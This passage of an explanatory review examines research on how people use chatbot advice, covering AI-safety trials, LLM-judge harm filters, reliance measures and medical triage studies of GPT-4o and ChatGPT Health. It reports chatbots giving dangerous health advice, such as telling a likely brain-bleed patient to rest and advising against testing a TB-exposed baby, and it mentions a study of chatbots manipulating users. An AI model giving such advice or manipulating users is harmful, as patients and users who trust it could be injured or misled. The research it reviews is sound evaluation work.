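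Even this limit holds only for people like the participants, using the chatbot as they did, and only if people who are harmed stay in the study to report it. In the AISI trial, 112 people did not complete the follow-up. A harm that affected 1% of the sample would have affected only 23 people, and all of them could have been among those 112.

It is even harder to tell whether chatbots cause harms that also happen without them. In each group of the AISI trial, about 6–8% of people developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above a clinical threshold, or got clearly worse, by the follow-up. Without a control group, someone could easily have blamed the chatbot. If a chatbot did raise such a rate from 7% to 8%, it would cause 10,000 extra cases among a million users, but a trial would need about 14,600 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the increase.

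Drop-out can distort more common outcomes too. In the month-long trial, 91% of those who began the conversations reached the final session, and about 90% of those who started the five-day trial finished it. Both teams checked that no group lost more people than another. This makes distortion less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the groups could lose equal numbers of different kinds of people. For example, people who felt uneasy might leave a friendly chatbot, while people who were bored might leave a cold one.

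### What an LLM judge can count

Nobody can check every reply in a large trial before the participant reads it, so AISI built an automatic filter. Doctors, therapists, career coaches and relationship counsellors helped write rules for grading advice from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful). Two experts graded each of about 6,700 AI-generated examples, and a third graded those where the first two were more than one level apart. AISI then used the grades to train a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, as an LLM judge.

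During the trial, the judge checked every reply from GPT-4o. If it flagged one, GPT-4o wrote another, and the participant never saw the first. This protected participants and let the researchers study what GPT-4o would have told them. The researchers later read the flagged replies and concluded that 0.09% of all replies were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one of these.

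The judge was right on 96% of its test examples, but such a judge would still raise mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose that 90 of 100,000 replies are harmful, and that the judge is right 96% of the time on harmful and safe replies alike:

| | Harmful replies | Safe replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 86 | 3,996 | 4,082 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 95,914 | 95,918 |
| Total | 90 | 99,910 | 100,000 |

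About 98% of the flagged replies are safe, so treating the share of flagged replies as the rate of harm would give 4.1% instead of the true 0.09%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a way to correct for the judge's errors. Researchers have people label a sample of replies, then use those labels to estimate how often the judge catches harmful replies and how often it wrongly flags safe ones (the false-alarm rate). They subtract the false-alarm rate from the share of replies the judge flagged, then divide by the difference between the two estimated rates. In the example, this is (4.08 − 4) ÷ (96 − 4), which gives back 0.09%.

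When harms are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate greatly changes the corrected estimate. If the rate were 3.9% instead of 4%, the same flags would imply that 0.2% of replies were harmful, more than twice the estimate at 4%. If it were 4.1%, the estimate would be negative. AISI's test set had 440 examples, half of them safe, which is only enough to estimate the false-alarm rate to within a few percentage points.

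The test was also easier than judging real conversations, which include plenty of unclear cases. The 440 examples left out the middle level of harm, and the team had already removed examples on which the experts disagreed widely. Agreement among the experts was low, at 0.35 on medical advice and 0.11 on mental health, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 96% is therefore the judge's accuracy on fairly clear cases.

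People need to read some of the flagged replies to find false alarms, and some of the unflagged ones to find harmful replies the judge missed. AISI's 0.09% is based only on flagged replies, so it leaves out any harmful reply the filter missed. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella left the same gap. One of them read a sample of conversations and found a concrete fault in all 128 that their judge had rated high-risk, but this doesn't show how many risky conversations the judge rated safe.

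Researchers have to read many unflagged replies to show that the judge missed few problems. If a researcher read 1,000 of the 95,918 in the example and found nothing wrong, the rule of three would still allow a rate of up to 0.3%, or nearly 290 missed problem replies. Reading more of the replies that the judge rated borderline would help.

A judge that works on one subject may fail on another. Akbulut and colleagues checked their judge against human labels on 499 replies, mainly about public policy, and then used it only on the policy conversations.

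### Old models

*Nature Medicine* received the Oxford paper in May 2025 and accepted it that October, and the university announced the results in 2026. AISI ran its trial in July 2025 with a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. Kirk and colleagues needed a model whose internals they could alter, so they used Llama 3.1, which was much smaller than the best models even then.

Error rates from these trials therefore go out of date quickly, while findings about how people behave, such as users leaving out symptoms, probably stay true for longer. The best remedy is to make the tests easy to repeat on each new model.

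### Ethics and the people left out

In the AISI trial, participants gave written consent, and the researchers told them that the advice came from an AI and to treat it with caution. Participants received information about mental health support after each session. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button that ended the conversation and alerted the researchers. Participants pressed it only for technical faults. Kirk and colleagues also sent them educational material every week and explained the study's purpose at the end.

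Pilot studies can catch problems early. Before the five-day trial, Akbulut and colleagues ran a two-day version with 119 people and noticed that the model sometimes made conversations more emotional. They rewrote its instructions before recruiting anyone else.

Some studies only work if the researchers mislead people. Someone who knows that a chatbot is about to manipulate them will be on guard, so in the manipulation study the researchers said they were testing an investment or health platform. The funds, supplements and charities were all fictitious, and participants couldn't leave the browser window to look them up. Afterwards they had to watch a video explaining the deception and take a quiz to show they understood it. In the five-day trial, participants believed that their bonus depended partly on how well they did in a task. Everyone got the full bonus, and after learning of the deception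 they could ask the team to delete their data.

These precautions limit what the trials can show. AISI tested GPT-4o with a filter that ordinary users don't have, so Luettgau and colleagues warn against concluding that AI advice is safe in general. Partly for ethical reasons, they recruited people from the general population rather than patients, and each participant had only one short conversation with the model. The manipulation study could put a small bonus at risk, but not participants' savings.

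Ethics boards should not allow experiments that leave a suicidal person alone with an unfiltered chatbot. Most evidence about people in that situation comes instead from test cases, simulated users, company records, and families' reports of what went wrong.

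## Do people follow a chatbot's advice when the stakes are high?

The best evidence so far suggests that people usually follow a chatbot's advice when the stakes are high. In AISI's trial, about three-quarters of the people who discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o said two to three weeks later that they had followed its advice. Among those with the most serious problems, 62% said so. It is harder to tell whether people relied on the advice too much, because most of it was probably sensible.

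### How researchers measure reliance

One common measure, the weight of advice, is how far someone moves towards the advice they receive. Researchers ask for an estimate, show the person the advice, and ask again:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a woman guesses that a plumber will charge £40 to fix a tap. A chatbot tells her £80, and she settles on £70. She has moved £30 of the £40 between her guess and the advice, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the chatbot, and 1 would mean she adopted its figure. The measure doesn't show whether the advice made her estimate more accurate. If plumbers actually charge £45, her first guess was closer.

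*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) measures how often people switch from a wrong answer to the right one when the AI is right, and how often they keep their right answer when the AI is wrong.

Suppose a man judges whether each of 100 emails is a scam, sees a chatbot's verdict, and then gives his final answer. He and the chatbot start out like this:

| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
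|---|---|---|
| Man right at first | 50 | 10 |
| Man wrong at first | 30 | 10 |

When he is wrong and the chatbot is right, he switches in 24 of 30 cases, a rate of 0.8. When he is right and the chatbot is wrong, he keeps his answer in only 4 of 10, a rate of 0.4. If he never changes an answer that the chatbot agrees with, his score rises from 60 to 78, even though he gives up six right answers.

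He would have scored 80 by copying the chatbot every time. When a chatbot is accurate, copying it blindly can score higher than relying on it only some of the time, so the score alone is a poor measure of over-reliance. The man may still want to use his own judgement if one of the chatbot's 20 mistakes would cost him his savings.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples made people better at switching to the AI's advice when it was right, but worse at keeping their own correct answer when the AI was wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong AI advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

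Researchers don't fully agree on how to measure reliance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) counts only cases where the person and the system first disagreed, since someone who agreed from the start may not have relied on the system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, found little research on whether they are valid across different fields. Switching to the AI's right answer even has conflicting names, "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another.

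Calculating the two rates requires a person's initial answer and a known correct answer. This is possible for tasks like the one in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), where people judged whether reviews were genuine or deceptive. There is no known correct answer to whether someone should confront a sister or leave a job, so trials of personal advice usually ask people whether they followed it.

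### What people did after talking to GPT-4o

Participants in the AISI trial chose to discuss health, careers or relationships. They first answered 16 questions on the subject, such as whether they often felt lonely or had debts that worried them, and then talked to GPT-4o about one issue. These are the shares who later told Luettgau and colleagues that they had followed its advice:

| Group | Followed the advice |
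|---|---|
| All eight personal advice groups | 75.6% |
| Personal advice, chatbot had background information | 77.7% |
| Personal advice, chatbot had no background information | 73.6% |
| Hobby chat (control) | 59.5% |

The hobby control group received about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, and most of its members said they followed them. Participants in every group may have wanted to please the researchers, so the 16-point gap between the advice groups and the control group is better evidence of the chatbot's influence than the 75.6% figure alone.

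Even the gap may partly reflect the amount of advice. The advice groups received more suggestions, and someone who took up only the easiest one could presumably still say they had followed the advice. People were more likely to follow advice when their conversations contained more of it, though the researchers didn't randomise the amount.

There is some evidence that people's reports of how much they rely on AI only weakly predict what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's ratings of their reliance on an AI with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. The AISI figures may be more accurate than this suggests, because remembering whether you did something specific, such as calling your brother, is probably easier than rating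 your own reliance.

Giving the chatbot background information about the person had a small effect, a difference of 4 percentage points (plausible range 0.2 to 8). Every version was told which issue the person had chosen, and the personalised versions were also given details such as the person's demographics and questionnaire answers. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that a product that remembers dozens of conversations could have a larger effect, but they didn't test one.

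Instructing the chatbot to give concrete advice made no clear difference to whether people followed it, and neither did instructing it to be careful. The concrete versions were told to suggest things like avoiding coffee for a few hours before bed, rather than just telling people to "try to work less". The careful versions were told to check whether the advice might be unsuitable for the person, and to refer them to an expert where necessary.

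Younger people, religious people and experienced chatbot users reported following advice more often than others did. The association with religion corresponds to an increase from 72% to about 81% in the chance of following advice. Nobody knows why, but religious participants may have discussed different problems or be more inclined to say yes. People who discussed their health reported following advice more often than those who discussed their careers, by about 8 points. People were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them.

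### Do people become more careful as the stakes rise?

Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users rely on chatbots as much when the stakes are high as when they are low, and that developers should therefore build strong safeguards rather than count on users' discretion. The evidence that stakes make no difference is much weaker than the evidence that people often follow advice.

The trial measured the severity of the person's problem separately from the stakes of the advice. A man whose marriage is collapsing has a severe problem, but advice to write down his feelings carries little risk. The two measures were weakly correlated, at 0.18.

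The researchers measured severity by combining people's own ratings with an LLM judge's. People were most likely to follow advice about moderately severe problems and least likely to follow it about very severe ones, though 62% still did. People in serious trouble may be too ill or overwhelmed to act on any advice, so the drop may not reflect caution.

To measure stakes, an LLM judge picked the most important piece of advice in each conversation and scored how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse, and how long it would take to carry out. Reading something counted as low in consequence, and getting divorced as very high. Time is an odd measure of stakes, because a two-month running plan takes many hours but usually risks little.

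More than 60% of people followed high-stakes advice. The best estimate was that people followed advice slightly less often as the stakes rose. The plausible range only just included no change, so the trial can't rule out a modest increase in caution. Very little of the advice was rated "very high" stakes, and the researchers left the seven people in that category out of their chart because they were too few to average reliably.

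Nobody randomised the stakes either, and people influence the advice they get. A cautious woman who is unhappy at work may steer the conversation towards talking to her manager, while a colleague who wants to resign may steer it towards resigning. If both then do what the chatbot suggested, the trial would record the same rate of following for low and high stakes, even though she was being careful and he had already made up his mind.

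More importantly, people should decide whether to rely on advice mainly by how good it is. If a chatbot tells a woman who has found a lump in her breast to see a doctor, the stakes are very high and she should follow the advice. AISI's filter blocked replies it classified as harmful, and it did so no more often when the stakes were high.

Much of the remaining advice was probably good. In *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people experienced in giving advice, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, compared replies to 50 Reddit posts about self-discipline without knowing who wrote them. They ranked replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the top-voted human comments, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. But top-voted Reddit comments aren't professional advice, and the researchers excluded posts about crises and self-harm.

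To show that people over-rely on a chatbot when the stakes are high, researchers would need to test whether people follow its bad advice. Medical scenarios with agreed right answers, like those in the Oxford trial, are better suited to such a test.

There is still reason for concern. A sensible person checks advice more carefully when a mistake could do serious harm, even if the adviser is usually right. The AISI measure doesn't distinguish people who asked a doctor before following the chatbot's advice from people who followed it straight away.

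### Did the advice make people feel better?

Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem had slightly lower well-being than the hobby group. The gap was 0.09 points on the study's scale (plausible range 0.03 to 0.15) and had almost disappeared by the follow-up.

The paper's abstract reports that personal advice "temporarily reduced well-being", while its discussion says that conversations "temporarily boosted well-being". These can both be true because the abstract compares the advice groups with the hobby (control) group, and the discussion compares people with how they felt beforehand. For example, if well-being rose by 0.12 points in the hobby group and by 0.03 in the advice groups, average well-being would rise in every group, but the advice groups would still be 0.09 points below the hobby group.

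Only the comparison with the control group is based on random assignment. A rise from the starting point could come from the conversation or from relief at being nearly finished. The comparison with the control group is also less discouraging than it may sound, because talking about a problem is often less cheerful than talking about a hobby, and probably would be even with a friend.

Luettgau and colleagues also asked people whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, and their well-being improved more. But both differences were at least as large in the hobby group, where following the advice might have meant trying a new recipe, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to the chatbot's help with people's problems.

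At the follow-up, people whose chatbot had background information were slightly better off (by 0.05 points) than those whose chatbot had none, but only level with the hobby group.

These results don't show that the advice was useless. Advice to retrain as a nurse could hardly bring benefits within three weeks, and a single 20-minute conversation would be unlikely to make a lasting difference to most people's well-being. The harm from bad career advice could be just as slow to appear.

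### Five days of personalised advice

The AISI trial suggests that people follow personalised advice a little more often. But in their five-day trial, Akbulut and colleagues found that personalisation at first made people less willing to act on advice.

The 992 people in the analysis talked to a chatbot about a different aspect of their relationships each day, such as setting boundaries or planning a difficult conversation. One group's chatbot started afresh every day, while another's received a summary of the earlier conversations. A third group's chatbot received a profile based on a long questionnaire about things like personality, values and recent life events. After each session, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether they would act on the advice.

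After the first session, the memory group's ratings were 0.34 points lower than those of the group without personalisation, and the profile group's were 0.39 points lower. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them too soon. But on the first day, the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember and only had the same personalisation instructions as the profile group's chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that these instructions may explain the lower ratings.

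Every group became more willing to act on the advice over the five days, and willingness rose fastest in the profile group. The estimates imply that this group's initial gap had shrunk by about half by the last day.

The two trials don't necessarily contradict each other. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people what they intended to do, and gave the chatbot detailed rules for using the extra information. AISI asked people what they had done, and gave the chatbot the information without such rules. Together the trials give little reason to expect a large effect from this kind of personalisation, though neither tested a chatbot with information gathered over years of use.

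Akbulut and colleagues also tested over-reliance with money at stake. At the end of the last session, participants listed up to 20 possible uses for a paperclip. They expected 10 cents for each valid use and another $2 if every use was valid, so including an invalid one put the $2 at risk. An AI assistant offered 20 suggestions. The researchers counted ten as plausible, such as resetting a router, and ten as impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal.

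Neither form of personalisation clearly changed how many impossible suggestions people copied. Over-reliance was similar across the groups, but not necessarily rare. The memory group copied about half a suggestion more from the plausible list than the group without personalisation, but this was an extra analysis and needs repeating.

The test separates useful reliance from over-reliance, which few tests do, but its list of impossible uses for a paperclip has at least one mistake. It includes replacing a compass needle, which a magnetised steel paperclip can do. The suggestions were also the same for everyone and had nothing to do with relationships, so someone who copies a silly idea about a paperclip might still be careful with advice about a marriage.

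By the end of the five days, people were more comfortable asking the chatbot for personal advice than asking a friend or an expert, by more than 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. Comfort with asking other people fell in the memory group and the group without personalisation, but not in the profile group. We can't tell from the trial whether chatbot use caused the fall. If it did, that would be worrying, because friends and experts are the people most likely to catch a chatbot's mistakes.

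### Do people distrust advice from a machine?

Some earlier research suggested people would rely too little on computer advice. Luettgau and colleagues cite 2015 work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey on algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when using it would be better. Luettgau's team found no sign of this in the AISI trial. But nobody in that trial received advice from a human, so it couldn't show whether people would have followed a human more readily.

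Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, made that comparison. They gave 189 people in the UK six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote arguments for the selfish choice and for the generous one. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy.

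People who read the selfish advice gave answers that were more than 10 points more selfish on a 100-point scale, and it made no clear difference whether the advice was attributed to a philosopher or a chatbot. Yet they rated the philosopher as more reliable, at 57.6 out of 100 against 51.1 for the chatbot. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a similar result among 6,896 people in 12 countries, who generally trusted human moral advisers more but still shifted their judgements towards the AI's advice. So people may express algorithm aversion when asked about trust but show little of it in their judgements.

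In a second experiment, Landes and colleagues tested whether people think less of a chatbot that makes mistakes. They asked 490 people to try a system called AdviceAI, which was GPT-4o instructed to give half of them useful answers and the other half absurd ones. One person asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, and the reply recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the useful advice at 38 and the absurd advice at −33.

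Both groups then saw a well-written argument from AdviceAI about a dilemma they had already answered. Their answers changed by an average of 18.5 points on a 100-point scale, and the absurd replies beforehand made no clear difference. Algorithm aversion would predict the opposite. The average probably overstates the usual effect, because the researchers had chosen dilemmas on which the advice had worked in the first experiment.

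Selfish advice changed people's answers by 22.2 points, compared with 14.8 points for generous advice. This may only be because many people started with generous answers, which left them more room to move in the selfish direction.

The third experiment varied the reasons given for the advice. Good reasons were no more persuasive than no reasons, but obviously absurd ones seem to have made people less likely to follow the advice. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each of a chatbot's replies separately and accept any that seem good enough.

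These dilemmas all had low stakes, and the participants didn't have to live with the result. People may well react differently when the stakes are higher. Dolan (2026), in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, reports on a study in which trust depended on how well the AI's communication style suited the severity of the situation.

If people judge serious advice in the same way, they would probably reject a chatbot's suggestion of an obviously absurd treatment for an infection. They would be much less likely to notice a wrong dose in an otherwise sensible answer, because they would need to know the right dose already.

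## Do chatbots help people make better health decisions?

In the Oxford trial, people who consulted a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than people who used a search engine or their own judgement. The models tested could usually name a relevant condition when given the case directly, so the greater medical knowledge of today's models may not be enough to improve people's decisions.

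### What the Oxford trial found

Bean and colleagues ran the trial between August and October 2024 with 1,298 UK adults. Each person read one or two of the ten scenarios, whose causes ranged from hay fever to a blood clot in the lungs. They then chose the health service they needed and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

One group used GPT-4o, another used Meta's Llama 3, and a third used Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, most often the NHS's. Each group gave 600 answers.

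| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

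GPT-4o's success rate was 29 percentage points lower when participants described the case to it than when it was given the written case. The success rate of participants' final answers was at least another 31 percentage points lower than GPT-4o's in those conversations.

Part of the second drop may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, so answers that named more conditions were more likely to count. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, while participants listed an average of 1.3.

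The comparison with the control group is fairer because every group answered the same question under the same rule. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition (right answers divided by wrong ones) were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users' answers were right, about 47% of the control group's answers would have been right.

Where people go for help matters more than whether they can name the illness, because someone who has never heard of a pulmonary embolism can still call an ambulance. The groups didn't clearly differ in how well they chose where to go. Only 43% of all answers matched the doctors' choice, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

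The trial could have missed a modest benefit. With 600 answers per group, it had a 90% chance of detecting a difference of about nine percentage points, according to the sample-size formula given earlier, but a much lower chance of detecting a difference of three. The control group also had a good alternative in the NHS website. People in countries without a free, reliable source like that might gain more from a chatbot.

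People who had used GPT-4o did no better than the control group but were more willing to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, so satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a chatbot has helped.

### How the information got lost

To find out what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of those participants gave more information later, either because the model asked or on their own. One person with symptoms of gallstones never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

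Some people also narrowed the conversation too early. Asking "Could this be related to stress?" invites an answer about stress, even if the cause is something else. One participant seems to have withheld symptoms to test whether the model's suggestions matched those symptoms.

Two people given the scenario of the young man with the sudden headache both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care, and told the other that it might be a migraine and to rest in a dark, quiet room. The second answer could have killed a real patient, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

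Adam Mahdi, one of the trial's leaders, told Science News that nobody knows why such small changes in wording had such a large effect. An obvious possible explanation is that only the person who got the right advice had said the headache came on suddenly, which is an important sign of bleeding on the brain. The other reply was still wrong, because a bad headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, and GPT-4o could have asked how the headache started.

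The models also made mistakes that had little to do with what people left out. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more details. Another gave too much weight to a passing mention of Saudi Arabia. One told a participant in the UK to call an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

The second breakdown came after the model had named a relevant condition, when participants had to pick it out from the other suggestions. Only 34% of the conditions that the models suggested were on the doctors' list, and participants did only slightly better, as 38.7% of the conditions they listed were correct. At least one person relied on the chatbot's tone, explaining that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

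Some people did correct the chatbot. In a scenario about kidney stones, Llama 3 misread the symptoms at first, but the participant corrected it and reached the right conclusion.

### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Medical exam questions test a different skill from advising a patient. Each question already contains the important facts in medical language, and the model only has to choose an answer from a list.

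Bean and colleagues compared their results with the models' scores on 236 questions from MedQA, a widely used set based on medical licensing exams. They chose questions about the same conditions as their scenarios. The models usually scored above the pass mark of about 60%. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it answered the matching scenario correctly. Some scenarios had few matching questions (only six for tinnitus), so the exam scores for individual conditions are uncertain, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

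The team also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which played the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the human results.

More importantly, the simulated patients poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. If simulation worked perfectly, a scenario that was 10 points easier for simulated patients would also be 10 points easier for people. For people using GPT-4o, such a scenario was only about 3 points easier when they had to choose care, and no easier when they had to name a condition.

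One reason is that simulated patients behaved too much alike. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Real people given the same scenario told the chatbot different things, asked different questions and drew different conclusions.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users upload medical records and connect data from wellness apps, according to Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026). Within days, a team at Mount Sinai in New York had tested its triage advice on how urgently a patient needs care and where to get it. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that ChatGPT Health judged 51.6% of emergencies to be less urgent than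 they were.

The team wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with only symptoms and medical history and another that added findings such as test results. They then varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether the message included a remark that might sway the judgement, such as a friend playing down the symptoms. This produced 960 answers. Half came from cases where the doctors had agreed on a single right answer:

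| Right advice | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The 51.6% error rate represents 33 wrong answers out of 64, and all 64 answers came from two scenarios. Of the 33 errors, 28 involved an asthma attack and five involved diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. One of the paper's peer reviewers pointed out that repeating a case with a different race or gender adds little information if the change rarely affects the answer. The result is therefore closer to a test of two emergencies than of 64 separate ones.

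In the asthma scenario, the patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used an inhaler four times with only partial relief. ChatGPT Health repeatedly described the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. After a reviewer questioned how few emergencies the study included, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four textbook ones: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health advised going to the emergency department in all 128 answers.

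The textbook cases are reassuring, but many people with an obvious stroke would call an ambulance without asking a chatbot. People are probably more likely to consult one about an illness that is slowly getting worse, like the asthma attack.

Over-triage attracted less attention but was more common in the test. When the patient could safely have stayed at home and the message contained no test results, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor 95.3% of the time.

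The test was unlike an ordinary conversation. The prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, to answer with one of four letters, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how much these rules affected the results.

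Their first experiment suggested that the rules were causing the errors. In an asthma scenario of their own, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter, but in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 of 25 to all 25. An earlier version of the paper concluded that natural conversation corrected the models' triage.

The second experiment, which used the Mount Sinai scenarios, contradicted that conclusion. The team gave six models the four emergency messages (two scenarios, each with and without test results) in several formats:

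| Message | Form of answer | Emergencies judged under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original test prompt | One letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | One letter | 21% |

Free text now looked worse, partly because of how the team scored it. Two language models had to assign each written answer to one of the four categories, none of which meant "today". For the diabetic emergency without test results, the typical advice was to check blood sugar and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. The scoring models often classified this as seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

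A doctor on the team considered the sampled answers of this kind safe and disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department. The three doctors at Mount Sinai, who took the opposite view, had based their answers on clinical guidelines and agreed closely with one another. Some of the 51.6% may therefore reflect doctors disagreeing about how urgent one asthma attack was.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues show that the format can greatly raise or lower the measured error rate. They can't tell how much of the change came from the advice and how much from the scoring, because each format produced new answers. They also didn't test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available where they worked, so their results don't show that its advice is safe.

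OpenAI replied that people don't typically use ChatGPT Health this way, according to Pulse, a magazine for British doctors. Digital Health Insights reported that the company designed it for conversations in which users add details in response to follow-up questions. The criticism is fair, since the test banned such questions, but it doesn't show that asking them would have led to the right advice.

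Ramaswamy and colleagues answered that their error rates are probably a lower bound, because real patients describe their symptoms less clearly than the scenarios did. The Oxford transcripts support the point about unclear descriptions. But real patients can also answer questions, so performance could be better or worse in real use. The Mount Sinai study establishes something narrower than its headline figure. In January 2026, ChatGPT Health repeatedly gave advice that three doctors considered too relaxed for one kind of asthma attack, and it often sent people to a doctor unnecessarily.

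### Turning an experience into a question

Follow-up questions can help only if the chatbot asks the right ones and the person answers. The young man with the headache might assume he has a hangover and ask which painkiller is best for one, without describing his symptoms. A chatbot could answer that question correctly even though he never mentioned that the pain began suddenly.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the preformulation gap, the distance between a vague or mistaken worry and a description a doctor could work with. Closing it requires working out which sensations matter, when they started, and what else about the patient could change their meaning, which doctors do by taking a history. The paper cites a 1975 study in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched the final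 one for 66 of 80 patients.

The team's main example is a message from someone who says they are throwing up and may have food poisoning. In July 2026, ChatGPT replied with a list of symptoms, advice about fluids and bland food, and reasons to seek urgent care. It asked questions only at the end, including whether the person had any major medical conditions.

Someone who feels very ill might stop reading after the advice about toast and bananas. If that person has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, the vomiting could be a sign of ketoacidosis. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage advice for patients, gives a similar example of a reply to a dizzy user that leaves the necessary question until the end.

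Hua and colleagues then tried four cases on three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In the other three, the patient wrote "chest hurt" and the models responded with warnings and questions. The models were least careful when the opening message sounded harmless, which is when patients who are mistaken about their condition most need to be asked questions.

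In those conversations, the patient eventually revealed the important facts whatever the model did. The researchers ran harder versions of two cases, in which a simulated patient gave medical details only if the model asked for them. In the vomiting case, the diabetes came up in only one of three conversations. Instructing the models to ask questions before giving advice stopped the premature advice, but then the diabetes didn't come up in any of the three. The models did better with a patient who had a sore calf after a long car journey, which could mean a blood clot. The journey came up every time.

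Every model identified the danger once the simulated patient mentioned the skipped insulin. The models had the necessary medical knowledge but hadn't obtained that fact earlier.

This was a demonstration with a few chosen cases, so it can't show how often chatbots miss important facts. It also didn't compare them with doctors or nurses, who miss things too. The final advice was usually cautious, and asking everyone with an upset stomach about a dozen rare dangers would have its own drawbacks.

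A patient's interpretation can also influence a model that has all the facts. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that, in borderline cases, ChatGPT Health changed its triage advice in 13.3% of answers when the prompt included a remark that could sway it, compared with 3.3% when it didn't. Slightly over half of all the changes were towards less urgent care.

### What happened in real conversations

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied 15,555 real health conversations from ChatGPT histories donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They used an LLM, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to score each health reply from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). They gave each conversation the score of its worst reply and classified scores of 3 or below as high-risk.

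By that standard, the share of high-risk conversations ranged from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan. Most replies were much better, and the median conversation scored 6. The high-risk rate was 8–12% for general health information, but 33–40% for questions about symptoms and 40–48% for questions about managing a condition.

Some of the faults were dangerous. ChatGPT advised diet and exercise for a user with severe anaemia who needed urgent care, and gave a pregnant user specific doses of medicines without suggesting that she consult anyone. In another conversation, it advised against testing a baby who had been exposed to tuberculosis for the disease.

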